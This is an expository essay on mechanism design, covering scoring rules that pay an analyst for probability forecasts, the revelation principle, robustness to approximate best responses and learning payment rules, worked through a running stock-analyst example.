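# Do agents paid to gather information report it truthfully? The best-response assumption in delegated information acquisition

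## Paying an agent to gather information and report it

In delegated information acquisition, a principal wants to know how likely something is and pays an agent to investigate. The agent does some research, forms an opinion and reports a probability. Once the outcome is known, the principal pays an amount that depends on both the report and the outcome, using a formula called a scoring rule. McCarthy characterised the scoring rules that reward honesty in 1956, and during the 1970s researchers developed them into a principled way of judging probability forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to the short history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). In more recent work by economists and computer scientists, the research is also costly to the agent, who knows nothing useful until he has done it and will do it only if the payment makes it worthwhile.

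The theory assumes that the agent best-responds. Given an announced rule, he chooses the effort and the report that give him the highest expected payment after costs. The principal therefore needs a rule under which the best report is also the truthful one. Whether a particular agent, human or artificial, chooses this way is an empirical question. A report is truthful if it matches what the agent believes, a best response if no other report would have paid him more on average, and accurate if it matches the facts. A report can have any one of these properties and lack another.

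### The manager and the analyst

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition*, start from a portfolio manager who is wondering whether to buy a stock and hires an analyst to study the company. Harder work gives the analyst better information and costs him more. He cares about his payment minus that cost; she cares about the return on her investment minus the payment. They play in this order:

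1. The manager announces a scoring rule S and commits to it.
2. The analyst picks one of several levels of effort. Level k costs him c<sub>k</sub>. The manager can see which level he picked, though the payment does not depend on it.
3. Chance settles the state ω (the stock will rise or fall), and the analyst alone receives a signal about it. How much the signal tells him depends on his effort.
4. The analyst reports a probability r.
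5. The manager decides whether to invest.
6. The state becomes public. The manager collects her return and pays the analyst S(r, ω).

In this version, only the analyst knows his costs and how reliable each level of effort makes his signal. His effort can also affect the state, since a published report on a company may shift its stock price. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) uses a simpler version, which is enough for a worked example. Its agent decides only whether to do the research, both sides know what a sensible person would believe after seeing each possible signal, and only the agent knows his cost.

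Suppose the stock is as likely to rise as to fall, so the prior is 1/2. If the analyst does the research, he gets a signal that is correct 80% of the time, whichever way the stock is going to move. He should therefore put the probability of a rise at 0.8 after a favourable signal and 0.2 after an unfavourable one. The manager gains 1 if she buys and the stock rises, and loses 3 if she buys and it falls, in units much larger than the analyst's pay. She should buy only when the probability of a rise exceeds 0.75, so she should buy after a favourable signal but not without research.

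### Proper scoring rules

If she pays the analyst one minus the distance between his report and the outcome, he has a reason to exaggerate. With a rise coded as 1 and a fall as 0, the payment is 1 − |ω − r|, where r is his report and ω is the outcome. An analyst who believes the probability of a rise is 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if he reports 0.8, but 0.8 if he reports 1. Under this rule, anyone who thinks a rise is more likely than not maximizes his expected payment by reporting 1.

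A scoring rule is *proper* if this never happens, that is, if for every belief q and every report r

E<sub>q</sub>[S(q, ω)] ≥ E<sub>q</sub>[S(r, ω)],

where E<sub>q</sub> is the average the agent expects given his own belief. It is *strictly proper* if the inequality is strict for every r other than q, so that the truth is the only best report. The weaker property promises rather little. A flat fee is proper, because a true report earns as much as any other.

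Squaring the distance cures the fault in the obvious rule. The quadratic rule, also known as the Brier rule, pays

S(r, ω) = 1 − (ω − r)².

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, use it in this form, with payments between 0 and 1. A little algebra shows that an analyst with belief q who reports r expects

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

Once the agent has his signal, he controls only the last term, and he brings it to zero by reporting truthfully. The rule is strictly proper, and the penalty for a misreport is exactly the square of its size.

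Without research the analyst reports 0.5 and receives 0.75 whatever happens. With research he reports 0.8 or 0.2 and receives 0.96 when the signal was right and 0.36 when it was wrong, so he expects 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.84. The research is therefore worth 0.09 to him, and under this rule the manager can only buy effort that costs him up to that amount. She pays 0.84 on average, but he would have received 0.75 of that for doing nothing. Li and colleagues argue that a principal should maximise this gain, the expected score with the research minus the expected score without it. They cap payments because she could otherwise make the gain as large as she liked by scaling up every payment. They prove that the best proper rule under such a cap is a V-shaped one, which in effect pays for naming the correct side of the prior and produces a larger gain than the quadratic rule.

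There is a picture behind all this, which Savage worked out in 1971. Plot the analyst's true belief along the horizontal axis and his expected payment up the vertical one. Each possible report is a straight line, because his expected payment from a fixed report is a weighted average of two fixed sums, one for each state. A rule is proper when the line for report r is the highest of all the lines at the point r. The highest points together trace a convex curve G, and every report's line touches that curve from below at its own belief. Conversely, any convex curve yields a proper rule through its supporting lines:

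S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r).

At a kink in G, G′ can be any slope between those on either side. The quadratic rule has G(q) = 1 − q + q². A rule is strictly proper if its curve G has no straight stretches.

The same picture shows the reward for effort. Research moves the analyst from 0.5 on the curve to either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, which raises the average height from 0.75 to 0.84. Research pays well where the curve bends a lot between the beliefs it might produce, and pays nothing where the curve is straight. However, a convex payoff curve for honest reports does not guarantee that honesty is the agent's best response. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, relay the observation that the plain-distance rule also has a convex curve, because its expected penalty for honest reports has the same shape as the quadratic rule's. The plain-distance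 rule fails because its payments are not the supporting lines of that curve.

### What the best-response assumption contains

"Best response" sounds like a single assumption. In the model it is at least five, and each can fail while the others hold.

The first part of the assumption is that the analyst cares only about expected payment minus cost. Suppose he also owns some of the stock and gains an extra 0.2r from talking it up. His best report is now q + 0.1, so he reports 0.9 when he believes 0.8. He is still maximising correctly, but the manager wrote the rule for someone with different interests. Risk aversion can also distort his report. A cautious analyst may prefer the certain 0.75 from reporting 0.5 to the gamble between 0.96 and 0.36 from reporting 0.8, as Liu and Saona show with a nearly identical example. When this part of the assumption fails, the rule is no longer proper for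 that analyst.

The agent is also assumed to hold correct beliefs. Chen and colleagues describe their agent as "almighty" because he knows what each level of effort costs, knows exactly how signals relate to states, and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose instead that an analyst thinks his signal is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. He honestly reports 0.95, and the manager receives the wrong number. No proper rule can fix this, because every proper rule leads him to expect the highest reward from reporting what he believes. His error also distorts his choice of effort. Under the quadratic rule he values the signal at 0.45² ≈ 0.20 and will pay up to that amount for it, but his overconfident reports earn him only about 0.07 from it. An analyst who thinks the same signal is right just 60% of the time values it at 0.01, so he turns down research that costs 0.05 and would have been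 worth 0.09 to him.

Then he has to find the maximum, which is harder than it looks because he must choose both whether to do the research and what to report. Before deciding on the research, he must work out what he would report after each signal, what those reports would earn on average, and how that compares with reporting 0.5 straight away. Small errors in the report lose him little near the maximum, where reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 loses him 0.01. A mistake about whether to do the research is more serious for the manager, because if he fails to see that the research is worth 0.09, he skips it and truthfully reports 0.5, and she learns nothing.

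Where several choices are equally good for the analyst, Chen and colleagues assume he takes the one the manager prefers, a standard convention in games where one side commits and the other responds. The convention matters under a rule like Liu and Saona's example, which pays 1 if the report falls on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. An analyst who believes 0.75 earns the same from reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, so all three are best responses. Chen and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes the truth uniquely best. Ties over effort are harder to avoid, because a thrifty manager creates them on purpose. If she knows that the research costs 0.09 and cuts the payment until it only just covers that cost, the analyst has no reason to prefer working. She has to pay slightly more or trust his goodwill.

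Finally, he treats each round alone. Chen and colleagues have to assume an agent who is myopic in this sense, because their manager uses his past choices to set his future pay. Suppose the research costs the analyst 0.04 and the manager has scaled the rule so that it is worth 0.05 to him. He nets 0.01 a round by working. If he refuses for one round and she concludes that his costs are high, she may restore the full quadratic rule, under which he nets 0.05 every round. A patient analyst gives up 0.01 once to gain an extra 0.04 in many later rounds. The manager has mistaken a bargaining move for evidence about his costs.

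### The revelation principle

Under the best-response assumption, a theorist can prove a result that makes the manager's problem tractable. Without that result, the manager would have to consider every possible payment formula and, for each, predict the report the analyst would send at every belief he might hold. Chen and colleagues call this optimisation computationally intractable. They avoid it by using the revelation principle, which Myerson established for a wide class of problems in 1979. Here, the principle implies that anything the manager can achieve with a rule that invites misreporting she can also achieve with a proper one.

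The proof is short. Take any rule S, proper or not, and suppose that at each belief q the analyst has a best report, ν(q). The manager can work out ν, since she knows the rule and knows that he maximises. Let her announce a new rule,

S′(r, ω) = S(ν(r), ω).

In effect she offers to do the misreporting for him. He states his belief, and she pays him as if he had sent the report that would have served that belief best under the old rule. Can he gain by misstating it? If his belief is q and he reports r, he gets what ν(r) would have earned him before. But he was free to send ν(r) before, and ν(q) was at least as good. So

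E<sub>q</sub>[S′(r, ω)] = E<sub>q</sub>[S(ν(r), ω)] ≤ E<sub>q</sub>[S(ν(q), ω)] = E<sub>q</sub>[S′(q, ω)],

and the new rule is proper. A truthful analyst receives exactly what he received before, in each state, so research is worth as much to him as it was and any cap on payments still holds. The manager used to see ν(q) and now sees q itself. Since ν(q) depends only on q, she can still do whatever she did before and perhaps something better.

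Brehmer and Gneiting prove the reporting half of this on its own, for forecasters with no effort to choose, and work out what it does to a number of rules in use. One family raises the distance between report and outcome to some power. With a power of 3, and payments of 1 − |ω − r|³, their formula for the best report comes to

r/(1 − r) = √(q/(1 − q)).

An analyst who believes 0.8 therefore reports 2/3, and one who believes 0.2 reports 1/3. The first analyst expects to earn 0.911 by reporting 2/3 but only 0.891 by reporting truthfully. To make this rule proper, the manager announces that a report of 0.8 will earn 0.963 if the stock rises and 0.704 if it falls, the same amounts that a report of 2/3 used to earn. The analyst now reports 0.8 and still expects 0.911. The research is worth about 0.036 to him under either version of the rule.

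This greatly simplifies the designer's problem. The designer can ignore the reporting scheme and only has to choose a convex curve that satisfies a condition on effort. The expected payment at the chosen level of effort must exceed the expected payment at any other level by at least the difference in cost (in the example, 0.84 − 0.75 ≥ c). This condition is linear in the payments, so a computer can solve the problem with standard methods. In the theorems, the main use of best response is to justify treating reports as truthful, which avoids the need for a theory of how people misreport.

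The argument has conditions of its own. A best report must exist, and Brehmer and Gneiting give a rule for which none does. It asks for a mean and a variance and charges the squared error divided by the stated variance, so a forecaster can always lower his expected penalty by stating a larger one. The report must also have room for the whole belief. Li and colleagues remark that if the principal asks only for the average of some quantity, restricting her to proper rules can cost her something. (For a rise-or-fall question the average and the whole belief are the same number, and the difficulty vanishes.)

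The argument also covers risk-averse agents because, as Liu and Saona observe, the new rule preserves the payment in every state and not only on average. However, *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (2021) gives an example with several players in which the principle fails when they follow cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice in which people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

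With several agents, the convention about ties becomes a stronger assumption. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, proves that the principle holds in every environment only if the principal assumes that the agents will play her favourite equilibrium. In his simplest counterexample, two agents each want to lie if the other lies and tell the truth if the other does, so both lying and both telling the truth are equilibria. He also shows that the principal doesn't need this assumption when agents' private information is independent, money enters everyone's payoff additively, and she can set payments freely. She can then adjust the payments until truth-telling is the only equilibrium, and give up almost nothing. With a single agent, the assumption reduces to the convention about ties already described, and adding a small amount of a strictly proper rule to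 the payment breaks any ties over what to report.

Lying may also be unpleasant or laborious in itself. *The revelation principle fails when the format of each agent's strategy is an action* (2020) reports Kephart and Conitzer's finding that the principle can fail when misreporting carries such a burden and telling the truth does not. The proof fails because, under the old rule, the burden of lying may have kept the analyst from sending some tempting report. The new rule removes that deterrent by having the manager misreport on his behalf.

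### Distortions the manager can undo

The proof implies that an untruthful report need not lose the manager any information. Suppose she has announced the cubed-distance rule and the analyst reports 2/3. If she takes the report at face value, it is below her threshold of 0.75 and she doesn't buy a stock she should buy. But if she knows how the rule distorts his reports, she can invert the formula, q = r²/(r² + (1 − r)²), to recover his belief of 0.8, and buy. To do this, she must be able to predict the distortion, and different beliefs must produce different reports.

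The plain-distance rule meets only half of that requirement. Its distortion is perfectly predictable, yet beliefs of 0.6 and 0.8 both come out as 1, and no amount of knowledge will separate them again. (If she happens to know that the analyst can only ever believe 0.2 or 0.8, she can still decode his 0s and 1s. That depends on her knowing his signal as well as he does.)

Unlike predictable distortion, unpredictable distortion can make a report useless even in small amounts. If an analyst always reports the opposite of what he believes, 0.2 for 0.8 and 0.8 for 0.2, a manager who knows this loses nothing, because she can reverse the numbers. An analyst who is honest nine times in ten, but reverses his report at random the tenth time, is less useful to her. When he reports 0.8, the chance of a rise is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Even if the manager knows his error rate and corrects for it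 exactly, the corrected figure is below the 0.75 she needs to buy, so she never buys and his research is no use to her.

Uncertainty about the agent has a similar effect. A report of 2/3 might come from an analyst shading a belief of 0.8 or from an honest analyst whose signal is right two times in three, and the manager should buy in only one of these cases. If the distortion stays constant, she can use a learning algorithm to compare many reports with their outcomes and find out which analyst she has.

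If an agent does not best-respond, his distortion may change when the manager changes the rule, and the revelation principle does not help her with this. A best-responding agent's distortion also changes with the rule, since he shades his report under the cubed-distance rule and tells the truth under the quadratic one. But the manager can compute that change in advance, because his new report is whichever one maximises the new payment. Without best response, the proof of the revelation principle fails in two places. Its inequality assumes that ν(q) was the best available report, and its conclusion that the agent will report truthfully under S′ assumes that he will find the best report again when the rule changes.

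An analyst might, from habit, move every report halfway towards 0.5, whatever the payment. Under the quadratic rule, he reports 0.65 when he believes 0.8, which lowers the value of the research to him from 0.09 to 0.0675. A manager who mistakes the habit for a best response and follows the recipe will announce that she'll do the shading for him. He still shades his report to 0.65, she shades it again to 0.575, and the research is now worth less than 0.04 to him. She would do better to pay him as if he had reported 0.8 whenever he reports 0.65. That restores the full 0.09, so he will do the research even if it costs him, say, 0.08, which he wouldn't under the quadratic rule. The new rule is improper, because an optimiser who believed 0.8 would report 0.65 under it, but it gets more work from this analyst than the proper rule did. So if the analyst doesn't best-respond, the manager can't assume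 that the best rule for her is a proper one.

That habit is at least the same under every payment rule. Suppose instead that the analyst reports 0.5 unless he expects to gain at least 0.1 by reporting something else. Under the quadratic rule, a truthful report of 0.8 gains him only 0.09 over 0.5, so he reports 0.5 even when he gets a signal for free. If the manager doubles all payments, the gain is 0.18 and he reports 0.8. In the theory, doubling the payments under a strictly proper rule does not change what anyone reports. Here it does, and the manager could not have learned this from the reports she collected under the first rule. To choose a rule well, she would need to know how he reports under each one she might announce, which she did not have to find out when she assumed he would best-respond.

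The table distinguishes truthfulness from best response for an analyst who believes the probability is 0.8 and cares only about his expected payment. None of the four cells shows whether his report is accurate, because his belief may be mistaken.

| | Best response | Not a best response |
|---|---|---|
| **Truthful** | Quadratic rule, reports 0.8. He expects 0.84, and no other report earns as much. | Cubed-distance rule, reports 0.8 anyway. He expects 0.891 and passes up 0.911. |
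| **Untruthful** | Cubed-distance rule, reports 2/3. He expects 0.911, the most he can get. | Quadratic rule, reports 0.65 from habit. He expects 0.8175 and passes up 0.84. |

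## Small reporting errors and the shape of the payment rule

Suppose the analyst never finds the best report exactly, but always comes within a small amount δ of the highest expected payment. Under the quadratic rule, a misreport lowers his expected payment by the square of its size, so his report can differ from his belief by at most √δ. If δ is 0.01, a hundredth of the largest possible payment, his report can be off by as much as 0.1, which is a large error in a probability. Some proper rules allow much larger errors. The rule that gives him the most reason to work also lets him report 0.51 when he believes 0.8, without lowering his expected payment.

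### The square-root bound

In the picture from the previous section, an analyst with belief q who reports r loses the gap at q between the curve G of honest payoffs and the line for his report,

G(q) − G(r) − G′(r)(q − r),

which is large when the curve bends a lot between r and q. A rule is *strongly proper* if, for some positive number λ, this gap is at least λ(r − q)² for every belief and every report. Call the largest such λ the rule's strength. If the analyst loses at most δ, then λ(r − q)² ≤ δ, and so

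|r − q| ≤ √(δ/λ).

The quadratic rule has a strength of 1. The definition comes from machine learning, where a trained model takes the agent's place and seldom minimises its expected penalty exactly. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) writes the multiple as λ/2, so its constant for the quadratic rule is 2. The paper also proves that a well-behaved proper rule is strongly proper exactly when its curve is strongly convex, meaning that it bends at least as much everywhere as some fixed parabola.

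Because of the square root, the manager has to quadruple the strength λ to halve the error bound. If payments must lie between 0 and 1, the strength cannot exceed 1, because an analyst who is certain of a rise and reports 0 loses at least λ, and the cap prevents him from losing more than 1. The quadratic rule therefore already gives the tightest bound of this kind that capped payments allow. Bao and Takatsu (2024), in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, prove that for a broad class of strictly proper rules the error bound cannot shrink faster than the square root of the loss. They also show that a rule must be strictly proper to give any useful bound on the distance between report and belief.

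Strict properness alone does not guarantee that reporting errors shrink as fast as the square root of the loss, though. The rule given by G(q) = 2(q − ½)⁴ is strictly proper because the curve has no straight stretches, but the curve is very flat in the middle. An analyst who believes 0.5 and reports 0.5 + x loses only 6x⁴ in expected payment, so a loss of 0.01 allows an error of 0.20. If the loss he tolerates falls to 0.0001, his largest error falls only to 0.06, whereas under the quadratic rule it falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

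Whether higher pay reduces reporting errors depends on whether δ grows with the payments. The analyst in the previous section who reports 0.5 unless he can gain at least 0.1 has a δ of 0.1 however large the payments are, so doubling them doubles the rule's strength and reduces his error. For the analyst who moves every report halfway towards 0.5, δ doubles with the payments, so his error doesn't change. A δ the manager estimated under one rule may therefore be wrong under another.

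The bound also assumes that he comes within δ after every signal. If he only comes within δ on average across signals, the bound applies to his average squared error and barely limits his error after rare signals. Suppose that one time in a hundred he finds conclusive proof that the stock will fall. If he reported each time that it was certain to rise, the worst possible error, his average payment under the quadratic rule would drop by only 0.01.

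The same arithmetic applies to an analyst who optimises perfectly but has a small outside interest in what he reports. If his report can win him at most δ from another source, he will never give up more than δ of his score to get it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, uses strong convexity in this way for the case where the principal knows only roughly what interest the expert has in her decision. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) gives a related definition that puts the imperfection in the rule, calling a rule *ε-approximately proper* if no misreport beats the truth by more than ε. This limits the gain from a lie but not the size of the lie. For example, a flat fee plus a bonus of ε for reporting 1 satisfies the definition, yet the analyst would do best to report 1 whatever he believes.

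### The rule that buys the most effort

In the running example, the quadratic rule makes the research worth 0.09 to the analyst. The V-shaped rule that Li and colleagues prove optimal pays him 1 if his report falls on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. He expects 0.8 if he does the research, since he is then right 80% of the time, and 0.5 if he guesses. The research is therefore worth 0.30 to him, so the manager can get the analyst to do research that costs him more than three times as much as under the quadratic rule.

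Both rules have the same cap, and the slopes of both curves go from −1 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1. Under the quadratic rule, the slope changes evenly across all beliefs. Under the V-shaped rule, whose curve is the larger of q and 1 − q, the entire change happens at the prior. Since the analyst starts at the prior, anything he learns moves his belief away from the kink, and he gets the full benefit of the change in slope. The quadratic curve also bends near 0 and 1, but this doesn't increase his gain from learning if his belief only ever reaches 0.2 or 0.8.

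When the prior is not one half, the two sides pay different amounts. If the prior probability of a rise is 0.8, a report above 0.8 pays 0.25 if the rise happens and a report below 0.8 pays 1 if it doesn't, so an analyst who has learned nothing is indifferent between them. Li and colleagues had peer grading in mind, where students predict whether a classmate's work meets each criterion and the instructor scores the predictions against marks from the teaching staff. Their rule pays most for spotting the rarer mistakes. The principal needs to know only the prior mean to set it up, and an error of ε in that mean reduces the incentive to work by at most 3ε. However, *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) shows that when the research takes time, the best rule may need intermediate options that pay something even for wrong predictions.

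The best rule's advantage over the quadratic rule grows as the research becomes less informative. Li and colleagues prove that when the best rule makes research worth c, the quadratic rule may make it worth as little as c². The running example is one of these worst cases, since 0.30² = 0.09. With a signal that is right 55% of the time, the best rule makes research worth 0.05 and the quadratic rule makes it worth 0.0025. Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* that the quadratic rule's failure in practice to make peer graders work hard enough motivated the search for better rules.

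The V-shaped rule creates the tie described in the previous section. An analyst who believes the probability is 0.8 earns the same from reporting 0.51, 0.80 or 1, so the rule's strength is zero. He reports truthfully only under the convention that he breaks ties in the manager's favour.

A manager who only needs to know which side of one half the analyst's belief falls on loses nothing by this. The V-shaped rule gives the analyst a much stronger incentive to report the correct side than the quadratic rule does. An analyst who believes 0.8 loses 0.6 under the V-shaped rule by reporting a number below one half, but loses only 0.09 under the quadratic rule by reporting 0.5. If he believes 0.55, the losses are 0.10 and 0.0025. Bao and Takatsu mention a parallel fact about classification, where rules that are not strictly proper can still give useful bounds because only the most likely label matters.

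Hartline and colleagues report a similar indifference when the principal wants to spend as little as possible. In their model, the agent pays a cost c to work on a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. He learns the answer with probability p and otherwise learns nothing. The smallest budget that gets him to work is 2c/p. He receives all of it for a correct answer, half for admitting that he doesn't know, and nothing for a wrong answer.

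With c = 0.1 and p = ½, a correct answer pays 0.4 and admitting ignorance pays 0.2. An agent who has learned nothing expects 0.2 whether he admits it or tosses a coin. If he works, he nets ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, the same as if he had admitted ignorance at once. So he can skip the work, guess, and still be best-responding. To make him lose 0.01 by skipping the work, and 0.01 by guessing when he has learned nothing, the principal has to raise the payment for a correct answer to 0.46 and the payment for admitting ignorance to 0.24.

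### Mixing the two rules

Mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule breaks the tie, and Li and colleagues point out that the principal gives up almost none of the incentive to work by doing so. That is enough for an analyst who optimises exactly. One who is careless about sums of 0.01 needs a larger dose. If the manager gives a weight of λ to the quadratic rule and 1 − λ to the V-shaped one, the mixture has a strength of λ and makes the research worth

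0.09λ + 0.30(1 − λ) = 0.30 − 0.21λ.

With a weight of one quarter on the quadratic rule, the research is worth 0.2475. A report of 0.8 pays 0.99 if the stock rises and 0.09 if it falls, so an analyst who believes 0.8 expects 0.81 if he reports it truthfully and 0.80 if he reports 0.6. A loss of 0.01 therefore corresponds to an error of 0.2, twice as large as under the pure quadratic rule. The table gives the figures for other weights.

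| Weight on the quadratic rule | Value of the research to the analyst | Lowest report from a belief of 0.8, for a loss of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 1/2 | 0.195 | 0.66 |
| 1/4 | 0.2475 | 0.60 |
| 1/10 | 0.279 | just above 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.30 | just above 0.50 |

No other rule under the same cap induces more effort for a given strength. If we subtract λ times the quadratic rule from any rule of strength λ, misreporting still never raises the agent's expected payment. The remainder is therefore a proper rule, and the cap limits its range to 1 − λ. By Li and colleagues' theorem, the V-shaped rule induces the most effort within that range. The first quarter of quadratic weight reduces effort by 0.0525 and raises the lowest report from about 0.50 to 0.60, while the remaining three quarters reduce effort by three times as much and raise the lowest report by only another 0.10.

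The analyst's slack applies to effort too. If he is content to come within 0.01 of the best payoff, he may skip research that would net him less than 0.01, so a manager who wants to be sure he does the research should subtract 0.01 from every figure in the middle column. Hartline and colleagues relax the assumption about effort differently. A student who takes on many tasks one at a time may find it computationally hard to work out the best plan, so they assume only that he never stops when one more task would raise his expected payoff. They prove that their simple rules remain approximately optimal for the instructor under this weaker assumption, though they still assume that the student reports what he has learned.

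### When an error changes the decision

The manager buys the stock only if the probability of a rise exceeds 0.75. If the analyst believes the probability is 0.8, which is 0.05 above that threshold, a reporting error of 0.1 or 0.2 can turn a purchase into a refusal. If she takes reports at face value, she can count on the right decision only when √(δ/λ) is less than 0.05. That requires a δ below 0.0025 under the quadratic rule and below about 0.0006 under the mixture with one quarter quadratic. By refusing, she gives up an expected gain of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, in units much larger than the analyst's pay. If he had believed 0.99, neither error would have changed her decision.

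A reporting error of size e can change her decision only if his belief lies within e of her threshold, where buying and not buying are almost equally good. Her expected gain from buying at belief q is 4q − 3, so a wrong decision lowers her expected payoff by at most 4e, which is 0.4 for an error of 0.1 and 0.8 for an error of 0.2.

Boutilier gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park unless the probability of rain is above some threshold. A reporting error doesn't change her decision if the reported and true probabilities are on the same side of the threshold. He shows that the principal can get much tighter bounds if the payment curve bends sharply near her decision thresholds, even if it bends less elsewhere.

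The manager could move the kink of the V-shaped rule to 0.75. A report above 0.75 would then pay 1/3 if the stock rises, and a report below 0.75 would pay 1 if it falls. An analyst who believes the stock will rise with probability 0.8 expects 0.267 from a report above the threshold and 0.2 from one below, so misleading her would lower his expected pay by 0.067. But doing the research now raises his expected pay by only 0.033, because without it he can report a low number and collect 1 half the time. The manager would want the kink at the prior to encourage effort, but at 0.75 to protect her decision from misreporting.

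She can have both by giving a weight of three quarters to the kink at one half and one quarter to the kink at 0.75. The payments are then:

| Report | If the stock rises | If the stock falls |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | 0.833 | 0 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The research is worth 0.233 under this rule, a little less than under the quadratic mixture. But an analyst who believes 0.8 now loses 0.017 if he reports a number between 0.5 and 0.75, so misreporting within a tolerance of 0.01 can no longer change the manager's decision. However, she learns only which of three intervals his belief lies in. This is suitable if she has one decision to make, but if she passes the forecast on to colleagues with their own thresholds, she is better off keeping some of the quadratic rule's even curvature.

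### Contracts for an agent who nearly best-responds

In contract theory, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) study agents who only approximately maximize their payoff, in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*. A principal commits in advance to a payment for each possible outcome, and each outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to her. The agent then picks an action that she cannot see, which determines the probability of each outcome. The researchers define a δ-best response as any action that leaves the agent less than δ below his highest expected payoff, and they assume he picks the one that is least profitable for the principal. An optimal δ-robust contract gives her the highest profit she can guarantee under that assumption.

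In their simplest example the agent has two free actions, one that always produces an outcome worth 1 to the principal and one that always produces nothing of value. In the standard theory the principal pays nothing, the agent breaks the tie in her favour, and she keeps 1. An agent with slack δ might choose the useless action instead, so the principal has to pay him δ for the good outcome and keeps 1 − δ.

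For the general case, let OPT be her profit from the best ordinary contract, with an agent who best-responds and breaks ties in her favour. Let SW be the largest surplus that any action creates, counting her gain and his cost. Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that her guaranteed profit lies between

OPT − 2√δ + δ and max{0, SW − δ}.

The guarantee never rises as δ grows, and it approaches OPT as δ shrinks to zero. In a plotted example with OPT = 0.7 and SW = 0.9, a slack of δ = 0.01 leaves the principal with a guarantee between 0.51 and 0.7. The upper limit matters when δ is large, because to earn anything the principal must make some productive action at least δ better for the agent than doing nothing, and that comes out of her profit. In some cases with many actions, the guarantee comes arbitrarily close to the lower limit, so a slack of 0.01 can lower her guarantee by almost 0.19.

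The principal secures the lower limit by giving the agent a fraction √δ of the profit she would otherwise keep. Suppose an action would have lowered her profit by x under the old contract. If the agent chooses it under the new one, he loses at least √δ × x. He tolerates losses up to δ, so x can be at most √δ. Her total loss, including the fraction she gave away, is at most 2√δ − δ. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds the best robust contract in polynomial time. In general games where one side commits first and the other responds, even approximating the best robust commitment is NP-hard.

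These results are about hidden actions, where the agent sends no report and his payment depends only on the outcome. The analyst's payment also depends on his report, he needs a plan for what to report after every signal, and the manager's profit depends on how she uses the number he reports. The formula for guaranteed profit therefore does not apply to the manager without modification.

Profit sharing also carries over, at least for reports. Suppose she takes any proper rule and adds a share s of the trading profit she makes by acting on the analyst's report. The combined rule is still proper, because a truthful report leads her to the decision that is best for her given his belief. A misreport that lowers her expected profit by x now lowers his expected pay by at least s × x, so an analyst with a slack of δ can cost her at most δ/s in expectation.

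The kink at 0.75 is equivalent to a payment of this kind. Her profit is 1 or −3 if she buys and 0 if she does not. Dividing it by three, and adding 1 whenever the stock falls, gives exactly the payments of the rule with that kink. At a weight of one quarter, the analyst's pay changes by one twelfth of his unit for each unit of hers, so making her miss a purchase worth 0.2 costs him the 0.017 worked out above. He does not need to know her threshold before he reports. Boutilier notes the same about his own scheme, provided the expert can check afterwards which decision the principal took.

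## Learning the payment rule from an agent whose reports may be wrong

So far the manager has known how good the analyst's signal is, which she needs to know to set his pay. If she hires him every week, she could try to learn this, along with what the research costs him. Each week she announces a payment rule, sees how hard he works, what he reports and what the stock does, and adjusts the rule for the next week. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm for this and prove that it learns a nearly optimal rule, but their proof requires the analyst to best-respond every week. The algorithm treats each report as his belief and each choice of effort as the result of an exact comparison of expected payoffs.

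### How the algorithm works

The manager has to find out how often each level of effort leads to each belief, and how much more one level costs than another. She estimates the frequencies by counting reports. If the analyst has done the research in 200 rounds and reported 0.8 in 104 of them, she puts the chance that research leads to a belief of 0.8 at 52%. Her margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds.

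She can't observe the analyst's costs, so she looks for the payment rule at which he switches between doing the research and not doing it. Suppose the research costs him 0.04 and she multiplies every payment under the quadratic rule by a scale s. Research then raises an honest analyst's expected payment by 0.09s, so he does it once s exceeds about 0.44. She can find that point by binary search. She tries one half and he works, tries one quarter and he doesn't, tries three eighths, and so on, halving the interval each time. At the switching point, the extra expected payment equals the extra cost, so she calculates the cost as 0.09 × 0.44, or about 0.04.

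Rounds away from the switching point are also informative. When the agent works, the research costs him at most the gain the principal calculates for him, and when he refuses, it costs at least that much. With three or more levels, some pairs may have no switching point, because a third level always beats one of them. The algorithm then picks the chain of other pairs with the least total uncertainty and adds up the cost differences along it.

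Next, for each level of effort, a linear program finds the most profitable proper rule among those that make that level the analyst's best choice. The revelation principle lets the manager ignore improper rules. Choosing between the levels is now a bandit problem, like that of a gambler dividing his plays between slot machines whose average payouts he doesn't know. Chen and colleagues use a standard solution, in which the manager assigns each level the highest profit still consistent with the data and aims for the level with the highest figure. If that figure is too high, the data she gets from trying the level will correct it.

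The resulting rule would often fail, because it leaves the analyst barely willing to do the research, and optimistic estimates reduce his pay further. The manager therefore adds a safety margin by blending in a rule under which she knows he clearly prefers the level she wants. With K levels of effort, this known rule gets a weight of K/t<sup>1/3</sup> in round t, capped at 1. For two levels, the weight is 0.2 after 1,000 rounds and 0.02 after a million. If he still picks another level, she runs a binary search between the blend and the known rule, which improves her estimates in the region where they failed.

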